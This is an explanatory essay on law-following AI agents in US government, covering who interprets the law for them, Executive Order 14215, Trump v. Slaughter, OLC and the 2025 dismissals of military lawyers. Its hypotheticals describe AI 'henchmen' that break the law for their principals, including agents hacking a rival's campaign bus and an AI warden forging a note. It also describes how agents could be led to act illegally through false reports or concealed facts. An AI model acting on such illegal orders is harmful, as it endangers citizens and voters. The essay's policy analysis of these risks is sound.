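# Who interprets the legal rules that bind government AI

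## Why obedience to law moves power to the interpreter

Governments are preparing to give more of their work to AI agents. Unlike earlier systems, which mostly produced text, agents act through a computer, for example by searching records, filing papers or sending orders. Each agent has a principal, the person or body it serves, and someone has to decide in advance what the agent will do when its principal orders something illegal. One answer is law-following AI, an agent that serves its principal but refuses actions that would break a specified set of laws. If the idea works, a leader can no longer get a plainly illegal order carried out just by giving it to a machine. But laws are often unclear, so the agent still needs an interpretation of what they require. Interpretive authority, the power to settle what a legal rule means for those who must apply it, therefore matters more as agents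 become more obedient to the settled meaning.

### The refusals that software would remove

A leader who wants something illegal done needs people to do it, and American law gives those people reasons to decline. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president. Civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, although its extent is unclear. Anyone who carries out an illegal order risks prosecution, perhaps under the next president, and in some cases a lawsuit for damages. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) starts from the observation that none of this works on software. Prison does not deter an AI agent. If its developers built it only to obey, the law affects its reasoning only insofar as breaking it could harm its principal.

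"Law-Following AI" uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law whenever their principal stood to gain on balance. A henchman would otherwise obey the law to keep its principal out of trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. In one of the paper's scenarios, set in 2032, a president in a close race sends a secret order through an AI adviser to a team of military cyber agents, which hack her rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. In another, a prison warden forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI, the civil rights statute does not apply to it because it is not a "person", the staff it deceived are not liable, and the prisoner cannot sue a state that has strong immunity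 under its own law.

These are thought experiments, and nobody has yet observed a government run on such agents. The human check they would replace also has a mixed record. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came to light because someone inside spoke up. In both cases, insiders acted on conscience to expose the abuse only after people had carried it out. An AI workforce built to keep government secrets would not expose it even then.

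### The case for law over developers' values

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose building agents that treat the law as binding in itself, and requiring the government to prove that an agent does so before using it for work such as policing or surveillance. They suggest that Congress attach this requirement to agencies' funding for buying and running the systems. The agents' duty to obey would cover core laws, such as constitutional and criminal law, but leave out much of the rest. Existing law places duties on persons, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan do not want to make AI agents into persons, so they propose a new category, the "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights.

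Earlier schemes for law-abiding machines had programmers translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, keep up with changes in the law, and consult human lawyers in hard cases. This is far more practical, and it also means that when the authoritative reading of a statute changes, every agent that follows that reading can change its conduct without reprogramming.

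Part of the case for training AI agents to follow the law rather than ethics is political. In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator, which Google had tuned to show a range of people, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics concluded that the company's staff were building their own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI developers are a small, unrepresentative group whose values others may fairly contest. Statutes, by contrast, are passed by elected legislatures. Lawyers also agree broadly on where to look for the law, its rules are usually clearer than ethical maxims, and it has established processes for resolving disputes about those rules, which ethics lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law is enough, since plenty of immoral conduct is legal.

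The last of these advantages depends on who runs the process. A statute gets its legitimacy from a public vote in two chambers, but legislators don't vote on a confidential memorandum that tells officials what the statute means. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for the related point that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. An agent that follows a confidential memorandum gives its writer's opinion the authority of the statute.

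Three of the ten questions in O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's research agenda concern interpretation, beginning with how an agent should decide whether an action is legal. An agent that relies on its own judgment might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and then act on them. Predicting what a court would say ties the agent to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. The president can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, so another open question is whether a law requiring agents to refuse some of them would unconstitutionally intrude on that power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but they want those arguments to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power.

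The remaining worry is that one district judge could change the law for every government AI agent at once. That judge would face enormous pressure, and even an honest judge's eccentricities would spread through the whole system. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

Every design therefore gives someone the final say on what the law means. An agent that relies on its own judgment gives it to the people who trained it, an agent that follows court rulings gives it to judges, and an agent that accepts the executive branch's official reading gives it to the president's lawyers. Leaving the question unsettled doesn't avoid the problem. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a military AI whose makers, in a hurry, train it to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first,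 and in some circumstances it obeys illegal orders.

### An order to send soldiers to the polls

Suppose the US Army uses an AI built to put the law first to direct troop movements. On the eve of a general election, the AI receives an order through the proper chain of command to send soldiers to polling places in several cities. Under 18 U.S.C. 592, *Troops at polls* (2022), it is a crime for anyone in the civil or military service of the United States to order, bring or keep troops at a place where a general or special election is under way, unless they are necessary "to repel armed enemies of the United States". Offenders face up to five years in prison and disqualification from federal office. The order comes with a statement that armed enemies threaten these polling places.

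Who decides whether there are any?

The AI cannot avoid answering the legal question, because either sending the soldiers or holding them back is an answer. Refusing is not obviously the safe choice, because voters are in danger if the enemies are real.

The rest of the sentence needs interpreting too. *Troops at Polls*, a commentary on the section, interprets it as covering people who use official authority to order armed personnel to the polls, but not the personnel who respond. An AI that turns a general's instruction into movement orders for forty units is arguably both following an order and giving orders. The commentary is not a court ruling, and the statute also covers anyone who has troops "under his authority or control", words that seem broad enough to cover the AI's role if they can apply to an AI at all. The "legal actor" category would help here, because Congress could tell the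 agent to refuse whatever would be a crime for a human officer in its place.

### Four powers over one rule

Four powers affect the order to send soldiers to the polls: writing the rule, amending it, interpreting it, and applying it to the facts. Someone who controls any one of them can get the soldiers sent, even if honest people hold the other three.

A law-following AI obeys a specified set of laws, so someone has to write the list of those laws as well as the statutes themselves. If the list omits section 592, even the best judicial reading of "armed enemies" will not change what the AI does.

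An older codification, *Title 26 The Elective Franchise*, traces the rule to an act of 25 February 1865 and contains a second exception, which allowed troops where they were necessary "to keep the peace at the polls". The present section has no such exception. Under the old wording, a credible forecast of disorder might have been enough to justify troops. A legislature that restored that wording could make the order lawful even if nobody believed there was an enemy.

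The phrase "armed enemies of the United States" could mean the forces of a country at war with the United States, but it could also include a terrorist group, a drug cartel, or protesters with rifles whom an official has labelled enemies. Legal theorists call this looseness in general words "open texture." An authority that adopts the widest reading removes most of the prohibition without changing the text in the U.S. Code.

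False information can defeat even the narrowest reading of a law. Suppose everyone agrees that soldiers may be sent to a polling place only against a foreign army. The AI can't see the street outside, so it relies on sensor data and officers' reports. If a false intelligence summary puts a foreign unit in the city, the order looks lawful. The soldiers then go, even though Congress drafted the law well, nobody tampered with the text, and the lawyers read it strictly.

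The four powers differ in how hard they are to use. Changing a federal statute is a public process that requires both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. One office can write a legal opinion in an afternoon, a report of the facts can take even less time, and neither is necessarily open to outsiders. Human officers have strong reason to doubt a strained reading of "armed enemies", since each one who passes the order along must consider the prison term that follows if a court later disagrees. If AI agents accept the official reading as settled, it only has to be adopted once, and the interpreter is left to do the checking that many people used to do, though badly and unevenly.

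Law-following agents are still better than henchmen, who would carry out a leader's orders without a legal opinion. A leader who relies on law-following agents has to get an opinion from somebody, who may say no and may leave a record. How much that protects anyone depends on how hard it is for the leader to get the wanted opinion or to act without one.

Capture means gaining control of an interpreter's answers by appointing, removing, threatening or paying the people who give them. In the polling-place case, the leader replaces the lawyer who reads "armed enemies" narrowly. Circumvention means leaving the interpreter in place but keeping the question from it, or acting before it answers or despite its answer. The order might refer to the school only as a "staging area", and the data that reaches the AI might omit that the school is a polling place on Tuesday. Advanced AI could help find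 such routes. Forethought lists finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards among the uses a small group might make of exclusive access to advanced AI.

### Who could answer

No single body interprets the law for the US government. Courts have the strongest claim to do so, and most American lawyers accept it. Inside the executive branch, presidents usually leave interpretation to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions the branch normally treats as binding. Commanders take advice from judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers of the armed forces. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within and report to both the agency head and Congress, must interpret the law before they can say that an official broke it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on national security surveillance,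 mostly in secret. Congress can rewrite a statute if it dislikes how the statute has been interpreted.

Much executive action never comes before a judge. Federal courts hear live disputes brought by an injured party, immunities block many suits against the government, and secrecy can hide an injury from the person who suffered it. Section 592 is a criminal statute, so enforcing it ordinarily falls to federal prosecutors, who work under an attorney general whom the president appoints and can dismiss. In their 2026 essay, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI systems may act faster than courts can intervene, leaving injured citizens to seek remedies afterward.

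These interpreters differ in whether an issue can reach them, whether their answers bind, who can remove them, whether their answers are public, and how fast they answer. A judge advocate's independence does little good if the AI has no way to refer an order to one. An inspector general can report that the deployment was illegal but cannot call the soldiers back. The president can dismiss an attorney general at will, while a federal judge keeps office unless Congress impeaches and convicts. If OLC decided in a confidential opinion that a cartel is an armed enemy, the people best placed to contest that reading might not learn of it until after the vote. The polls are open for a day, so a judgment the following week would be too late for anyone who saw the soldiers and went home without voting.

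## The president's power to interpret law for the executive branch

Anyone who builds an AI agent to follow the executive branch's official reading of the law must decide whose reading is official. President Trump addressed this in Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), which he signed on 18 February 2025. Under the order, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind every executive branch employee in their official duties. The order doesn't mention AI. Most of it concerns independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress designed to work at some distance from the president. The rule on legal interpretation takes up three sentences near the end.

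### The text of the order

According to Section 1, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who cannot do all the work himself, so other officials do it under his supervision and he answers to the voters for them. The section also states that independent agencies had largely escaped that supervision and could issue major regulations without his review. It therefore requires every agency to submit significant regulations to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. Section 2 defines the order's terms and exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

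The next four sections give the White House practical means of control. Section 3 adds the review requirement to an older order on regulations. Under section 4, the president's budget director sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how well they meet them. Section 5 lets the director stop an agency from spending money on particular activities if the restriction is lawful. Section 6 requires agency chairmen to consult White House policy staff and puts a White House liaison in each agency. An agency head who disputes the president's reading of a statute therefore does so while the White House has some control over her agency's spending.

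Under Section 7, the president and the attorney general, who is subject to the president's "supervision and control", provide authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch. Their opinions are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, unless the president authorises it or the attorney general does so in writing.

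The ban in the third sentence probably still allows an agency lawyer to write to her boss that a plan is illegal, because she is not yet stating the position of the United States. But once the president has given a contrary opinion, nobody in the agency may act on what she wrote. Section 7 does not require the president to put his opinion in writing, give reasons, publish it or consult a lawyer first. It also does not mention the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

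Section 8 contains the usual reservations that nothing in the order impairs authority the law grants to an agency or its head, and that officials must carry the order out "consistent with applicable law". The reservation is circular here because whether a statute leaves a decision to an agency head or to the president depends on what the statute means, and under section 7 the president and the attorney general decide that question.

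The order takes its definition of "employees" from a section of the U.S. Code that describes people appointed to the civil service. That definition excludes an AI agent but covers the staff who choose the agent's legal sources and write its instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the agent to consult government lawyers, and a lawyer who gave the agent a reading that the president had rejected would be breaking the order.

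### The ordinary chain of legal advice

The principle in section 7 is much older than the order. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed OLC, described how it normally worked in his late February 2025 essay for Executive Functions, *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*. More than 20,000 lawyers advise the executive branch's roughly four million people. A legal question usually starts with an agency lawyer, who works under the agency's general counsel. Above them is OLC, which answers on behalf of the attorney general, who answers on behalf of a president who is busy and often not a lawyer. The president can overrule any of them, with advice from the White House counsel, but presidents very rarely did.

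OLC's opinions bind mainly because of the office's position in the executive branch. Agency lawyers treat the Justice Department's interpretations as settled, and only the attorney general or the president can reverse them. OLC has overruled an inspector general on whether a complaint had to go to Congress. Its career attorneys and past opinions add to its authority, since those opinions generally favour presidential power but often restrain it. Officials who follow OLC's advice also gain some protection from prosecution, because the department that would prosecute them has called the act lawful. Yet the arrangement rests on custom and delegation. Goldsmith writes that only the president's final authority is fixed, and that the president can organise the rest as he likes.

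In a "best practices" memo, OLC says it aspires to give advice based on its "best understanding of what the law requires", rather than an advocate's defence of what the administration wants to do. It also accepts in the memo that its analysis may reflect its duty to help the president achieve his objectives within the law. These two commitments can conflict in a close case, and nobody outside the executive branch enforces either.

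Goldsmith thinks that every administration since Gerald Ford's accepted that a president's legal advisers must not simply approve whatever he wants, with possible exceptions early in George W. Bush's, when OLC secretly approved surveillance programmes. He does not claim that presidents' lawyers were ever as detached as judges. They looked for lawful ways to do what the president wanted, and sometimes told him there weren't any. George Washington set the pattern in 1793, when he heard conflicting views from three members of his cabinet on whether his Neutrality Proclamation was legal.

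### How the chain changed in 2025

Goldsmith describes four steps by which the new administration removed that resistance. First, it chose Trump's former personal lawyers as attorney general and White House counsel, and nominated others for deputy attorney general and solicitor general. John F. Kennedy had made his brother attorney general, but Goldsmith finds no earlier president who went this far. The administration also dismissed or reassigned dozens of government lawyers, and the defence secretary fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

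The job of interpreting the law then moved to the White House. Trump's press secretary said the White House counsel had approved a freeze on federal spending, which has since been withdrawn. OLC would normally have examined the freeze and would probably have disliked it. At least two of the president's positions, on birthright citizenship and on his power to withhold money that Congress had appropriated, contradicted existing OLC opinions. The White House counsel's office had only a handful of lawyers, too few to analyse dozens of contested measures seriously.

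Goldsmith's claim that OLC had lost its role more generally is harder to check. He inferred it from the quality of the orders and from what several people had told him, and he wrote roughly five weeks into the term. His evidence on appointments and the press secretary's statements is public and much firmer.

The third step was to issue directives, the most general of which was Executive Order 14215. In another, the birthright citizenship order, Trump adopted a reading of the Fourteenth Amendment that denied citizenship to many children born in the United States to parents there illegally or temporarily, and made it the policy of every department. Goldsmith points out that this reading conflicted with a Supreme Court decision, long practice, and OLC's view. If AI agents had been processing passport applications under the official reading, they could have begun refusing these children passports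 as soon as the order took effect, without any clerk deciding whether to comply.

In the TikTok order, Trump directed the attorney general not to enforce a statute against the video app and to tell private companies they could ignore the statute. Goldsmith thinks this may be the most clearly unlawful of the early orders, because the only reason for it was disagreement with Congress's policy, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1838 that presidents have no general power to set laws aside. A law-following AI might not have blocked the order, because it required officials to do almost nothing. For AI agents to block such an order, Congress would have to give them a duty to enforce the law as well as a duty not to break it, which would give them much more power.

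Finally, when judges temporarily blocked cuts to foreign aid and to grants for the states, the Justice Department read their orders as narrowly as it could and continued similar cuts under other claimed authority. It also blamed delays on logistics. Goldsmith writes that earlier administrations had used all of these tactics, but never on this scale.

### The case for a single presidential reading

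Goldsmith himself accepts much of the case for section 7. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws be faithfully executed, and he can't carry out a law without deciding what it means. Because the executive power is his, his decision binds the people who exercise it for him.

Thousands of lawyers will also disagree with one another. If the State Department and the immigration service read a citizenship statute differently, the same person could get a passport from one and a deportation notice from the other, so somebody has to settle the question for both. That is a good argument for a single interpreter, but it doesn't show that the president should personally fill that role, since the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had been settling such disputes for decades.

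The argument from elections addresses that gap, since voters choose the president but not OLC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the power to dismiss officials, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when the government uses power badly, the people should know "whom to blame" and "whom to fire". Voters can hold the president responsible for a legal interpretation only if they can see it, and section 7 lets him keep his opinions secret. Elections are also a weak check on a second-term president, who can't run again.

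Mark Paoletta, later general counsel of the White House budget office, complained in 2024 that too many lawyers in Trump's first term "disagreed with the president and tried to thwart him". He meant Trump's own appointees. Goldsmith grants that some government lawyers read the law too strictly. Such mistakes can also be hard to correct. Someone harmed by a policy that a lawyer wrongly approved may be able to sue, but when a lawyer wrongly forbids a policy there may be nothing to sue over, and voters don't get a lawful policy they chose.

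That is a real drawback, but under the old chain the president could remedy it by hearing the lawyer's reasons and then overruling her. Goldsmith objects to a system in which nobody gives the president reasons. He compares it to a court that decided cases without regard to the law, which would still hold the judicial power but whose rulings nobody would call proper.

### An order that software could enforce

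No administration can ensure that 20,000 lawyers all apply the president's reading of the law. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office saying "do this, do that" and nothing would happen. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Goldsmith, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that AI could remove much of this limit within three to five years. He imagines an "oracle", an AI system trained on the president's speeches, posts and reactions to a sample of its decisions. Officials would have to consult it before carrying out a policy. A model could also score every asylum application, and the White House could set how generous the scoring was.

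Goldsmith doubted that the government was competent to build such a system so soon. He also doubted that a president's wishes were stable enough to train on. Trump had said he would not have wanted the second of two strikes on a boat off Venezuela, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have ordered it. Rozenshtein's better reply was that the system need only track the president's wishes more closely than about three million civilian employees do. That seems plausible for routine decisions on benefits or visas, but much less so for a military strike.

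Section 7 narrows the difference between an agent trained to obey the law and an oracle trained to please the president. An agent that follows the executive branch's official reading of the law will do what the oracle would have done whenever the president states a wish as a legal opinion.

### Whether Congress can require an AI to refuse the president's reading

Suppose Congress bars agencies from spending money on any AI agent that would commit acts that are federal crimes when a human official commits them. The statute adds that the president's interpretation of those crimes does not bind the agent. The president then declares a troop deployment lawful, but the agent refuses to assist with it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan did not resolve this conflict in 2025, and the Supreme Court has since made it harder for Congress to prevail.

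In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the FTC because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed him to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction the Supreme Court had upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled that decision. Roberts reasoned for the majority that officials who carry out the law exercise only the president's power, so he must be able to remove them at will.

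The president's lawyers would apply this to AI by citing a line that Roberts quotes from *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which describes interpreting a statute in order to implement it as "the very essence of 'execution' of the law". If that work belongs to the president, a machine that does it and won't accept his correction resembles a commissioner he can't fire. The machine is worse for him in one respect, because he can pick someone else when a commissioner's term ends, but every agent Congress allowed him to buy would refuse his correction in the same way.

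Congress's lawyers could reply that *Slaughter* is about people who hold office. An AI agent holds no office, and the president can switch it off and give the job to a human official who must follow section 7. On this view, the statute denies him a tool but doesn't affect his control of his subordinates. According to the Congressional Research Service in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for how agencies work. This reply is strongest while agencies have enough staff to do the work without the AI agent, and it will weaken as they let those people go.

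Criminal law gives Congress a better argument. A president's broad reading of "armed enemies" in the polling-place statute does not bind the court that tries the officers who sent the troops. If Congress can threaten a general with prison for acting on a wrong presidential reading, it is hard to see why it can't require a machine to decline to act on it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* supports this approach by treating the clause on faithful execution as a source of "duty, not power". Her dissent is not law, but the majority also accepted that the president is "not all powerful" and cited the 1952 case in which the Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills.

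The difficulty is that the agent refuses before any court has ruled, whereas a general acts on the president's reading of the law and a court judges it afterwards. Congress would therefore be letting whoever trained or instructed the agent, rather than the president, interpret the law first.

Whether a statute survives in court will probably depend on how it handles that difficulty. The easiest version to defend would have an agent refuse only when a court has already rejected the president's reading, or when no competent lawyer could hold it. A law that preferred the agent's own judgment on questions that lawyers honestly dispute would be at serious risk before the present Court. So would one that let an official of Congress settle those questions, because in *Bowsher* the Court struck down a law that gave executive decisions to an officer whom Congress could remove. But the version that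 is easiest to defend would do least in unsettled cases, where a president gains most from choosing the reading.

The Court's other removal ruling of the same day, *Trump v. Cook*, gives Congress little help. The justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her case continues, as Texas Standard reported. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads it more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". Either reading is hard to extend to AI agents, which have no such history.

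### Reforming OLC after *Slaughter*

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, cited Executive Order 14215 in his *Slaughter* concurrence as an example of how far presidents had already extended White House review to independent agencies. He worried that the president now also controls those agencies' powers to make rules and judge disputes. Gorsuch did not discuss section 7, but it makes his concern more serious. A president who can direct an agency to write a regulation and also say what it means has two separate powers over any AI agent that obeys the regulation.

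One way to reform OLC would be to protect its head from dismissal. The Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether Congress may still protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the president. The head of OLC might qualify, since the position answers to the attorney general. However, the Court had earlier described the exception for inferior officers as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking role, which hardly fits someone whose opinions bind the whole executive branch. Even if the head of OLC were protected, a president could ask the White House counsel for an opinion instead, or issue one himself.

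Procedural rules look safer. The Congressional Research Service lists several that Congress could impose on commissions, such as requiring a quorum before an agency acts. A comparable rule could require a written OLC opinion, with a copy to Congress, before an AI agent takes part in certain operations. The president would probably object to sharing advice on secret matters. Gorsuch also points out that a president who values his authority has reason to veto a bill that reduces it, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A loyal head of OLC could still approve whatever the president wanted, but he would have to give Congress his reasons under his own name.

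## The removal of the top military lawyers

Congress has already tried to give one group of executive branch lawyers, the military's judge advocates, some independence from the officials they advise. A statute has protected their "independent legal advice" since 2004. On 21 February 2025, three days after Trump signed his order on legal interpretation, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was replacing the Judge Advocates General, the most senior of these lawyers in each service.

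### Two dismissals and a vacancy

Two Judge Advocates General were dismissed, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger of the Army and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer of the Air Force, though many accounts, including Goldsmith's essay for Executive Functions, count three. The Navy had no Judge Advocate General at the time. Vice Admiral Christopher French had asked to retire after about three months in the post and left on 1 January 2025, according to a message that Rear Admiral Lia Reynolds sent the Navy's lawyers when she took over his duties. She kept those duties after the February announcement, as Military.com reported in *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). The miscount probably arose because Hegseth asked for new nominees for all three posts.

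Hegseth explained the removals by telling Fox News that he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks to anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* A day later he told reporters that he meant "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also said he wanted the best possible recommendations on "lawful orders", which is reasonable. But commanders need a lawyer partly to find out whether an order is lawful, and a lawyer who concludes that it isn't will look like a roadblock to whoever gave it.

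He also complained that these lawyers were traditionally "chosen by each other". Richard Harding, a former Air Force Judge Advocate General, told the magazine that non-lawyers make up more than 90 per cent of the boards that select them. Diversity policy may have been another motive, one that had little to do with legal advice. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, the social media account LibsofTikTok accused Berger a week before his dismissal of defying Hegseth's policy against diversity programmes, and the Army denied the accusation.

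Bobby Christine became the Army's Judge Advocate General on 1 July 2025. He was a National Guard general, a serving district attorney in Georgia and a former US attorney there, according to *Bobby Christine Named U.S. Judge Advocate General* (2025), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys. In August, Major General David Bligh became the second Marine to lead the Navy's lawyers and the first since 1878, Military Times reported in *Navy welcomes service's next top uniformed lawyer* (2025).

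The Air Force took much longer to name a replacement. Plummer's deputy, Major General Rebecca Vernon, filled in until she stepped down in October to retire. In December the White House nominated Christopher Eason, an Oklahoma Air National Guard general who works as a federal prosecutor in civilian life, according to Defense One's *Nearly 300 days after purge, Pentagon taps new Air Force vice chief* (2025). All three choices had military legal experience, so they were not simply political outsiders. However, Lawfare reported that Hegseth had commissioned his personal lawyer, Timothy Parlatore, as a commander in the Navy's Judge Advocate General's Corps.

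### What judge advocates do

The Air Force alone has about 1,300 judge advocates on active duty. Judge advocates prosecute and defend soldiers at courts-martial, review new weapons, and advise commanders on matters from contracts to the treatment of prisoners. In combat operations they check proposed targets against the law of war, asking whether the target is military, whether the attackers have taken precautions to spare civilians, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. One adviser told the researcher Craig Jones that he had given legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan.

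They also help draft rules of engagement, the instructions that tell troops when they may use force. These rules are often stricter than the law of war, because a government may want to avoid civilian deaths that would be legal. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy Judge Advocate General of the Air Force, says that lawyers only advise on the rules and that the defence secretary and ultimately the president are responsible for them.

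Some judge advocates have argued that the advice became too restrictive. David French, a former Army lawyer, wrote in 2015 that the rules had moved combat decisions from "experienced warriors" to "far less experienced lawyers". Charles Pede, then the Army's Judge Advocate General, made a more specific complaint in 2021. He feared that officers and lawyers, after nearly 20 years under tight counterterrorism rules, had come to mistake those rules for the law of war itself. An army with the same habits might hold back from lawful attacks in a war with another great power, and lose soldiers because of it.

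Pede had led the corps, and the problem he described is real. He implies that the remedy is better training in the difference between law and policy, and looser rules where the policy no longer makes sense. A defence secretary can change the rules without dismissing anyone, and the Trump administration had already given commanders more freedom to order airstrikes. French himself objected to the dismissals ten years after his original criticism. He wrote that removing judge advocates "doesn't change the rules" and can make the advice worse. Steven Lepper, another former Air Force lawyer, complained in 2026 that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions.

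### The objections of 2003

The law on independent advice followed two disputes in which civilian officials overrode the uniformed lawyers. In January 2003 the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, set up a working group, led by the Air Force's civilian general counsel, to decide which interrogation methods the military could use on prisoners from the war in Afghanistan. OLC gave the group an opinion in which it interpreted the ban on torture very narrowly and claimed that criminal statutes could not limit interrogations the president ordered in wartime.

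The senior lawyers of all four services objected in writing in February and March. Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force warned that some of the harsher methods amounted on their face to crimes such as assault, and that interrogators and their commanders could be prosecuted. Major General Thomas Romig of the Army doubted that any court would accept OLC's view of the president's power.

Their memos changed little. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2008 inquiry into the treatment of detainees, the working group had to treat the OLC opinion as controlling. The group's leaders finished the report in April without showing the final version to the service lawyers who had objected, several of whom learned only in 2004 that it existed. Rumsfeld approved 24 methods for Guantánamo, leaving out the most extreme ones the group had considered. In December 2003 OLC's new head, Jack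 Goldsmith, who would later criticise the 2025 dismissals, told the Pentagon to stop relying on the opinion. The judge advocates had reached much the same conclusion ten months earlier, but only OLC could withdraw the opinion.

The other dispute was over who ran the Air Force's lawyers. In 2003 the Air Force secretary tried to give the civilian general counsel authority over its uniformed lawyers. Congress responded in October 2004 with the ban on interference. Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, also pressed to raise the rank of the top lawyers so that their warnings would reach senior officials. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress set a two-star minimum for the Army's top lawyer in 2006 and required a third star in 2008, though Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the top lawyers' third star to 2006. Congress dropped the three-star requirement in 2016, so Hegseth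 needed no new law for his plan to return the posts to two stars. Harding thinks two-star lawyers will miss meetings where their advice matters.

### Why the statute did not prevent the dismissals

For the Army, 10 U.S.C. 7037 (*Judge Advocate General, Deputy Judge Advocate General, and general officers*) bars any "officer or employee of the Department of Defense" from interfering with the Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the Army secretary or the chief of staff. It also protects judge advocates who advise commanders in the field. The Navy and Air Force have nearly identical provisions.

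Democratic senators on the Armed Services Committee argued that the dismissals broke this law. *Hirono Leads SASC Colleagues in Demanding Answers on Abrupt Firings*, from Senator Hirono's office, sets out their argument that arbitrarily removing an adviser interferes with the adviser's work. Hegseth said he had removed the lawyers to clear away obstacles to orders, which supports their argument. So does the statute's history. Until 2004 it said the president could end a Judge Advocate General's appointment "at any time". Congress replaced those words with a plain four-year term when it added the ban.

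The case for the administration is stronger, though. Deleting an express power of removal does not forbid removal, and American courts have long held that a fixed term does not by itself stop a president from dismissing someone early. The statute lists no grounds for dismissal. The ban also applies to Defense Department personnel, a term that does not obviously include the president, and Hegseth presented the replacements as a decision he and the president had made together. The section also sets no penalty and gives a dismissed lawyer no right to sue.

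In December 2025 Congress required the defence secretary to tell the armed services committees, within five days, that a Judge Advocate General "is being removed" and why. The requirement was meant to help the senators, but it weakened their argument, because a rule about explaining early removals makes sense only if early removals can be lawful. One former judge advocate expected the explanations to offer "generic rationale", according to Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025). The services often announce a dismissal with little more than the phrase "loss of trust and confidence".

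A law that allowed Judge Advocates General to be dismissed only for misconduct would face a challenge under *Trump v. Slaughter*. They may have a better claim than the head of OLC to the exception for inferior officers, because their duties are limited and their advice does not bind the people who receive it. But they are also military officers, so the president would invoke his powers as commander-in-chief as well as the arguments that won him *Slaughter*.

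Even if military lawyers had complete job security, the statute would protect only their ability to give advice, without requiring anyone to follow it. When George W. Bush signed the 2004 act, he said in a signing statement that he would interpret the ban consistently with the power of the attorney general and the Pentagon's general counsel to give opinions that bind all military lawyers. On that reading, a judge advocate could no longer advise a commander that a plan is illegal once one of those officials had issued an opinion that it is legal.

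### Changes to the corps through 2026

Hegseth went on to reorganise the corps. In 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, he ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of military legal offices (TAG24, *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*). According to an official account published by Joint Base San Antonio, his reasons were that judge advocates were sometimes stuck with civilian work that belonged with general counsels, and that they should concentrate on subjects such as military justice and the law of armed conflict. A commander short of lawyers in the field might well agree, but this division of work would also give more legal questions to political appointees, whom the statute on independent advice does not cover.

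In May, Hegseth created a panel to review the military legal system. It reports to him, and the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, supervises it. The year before, Hegseth had disbanded a 13-member panel of independent experts that reported to Congress, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Ira Rushing, a National Guard judge advocate, told Military Times that parts of the system do need reform, such as boards that take nearly two years to correct a service record.

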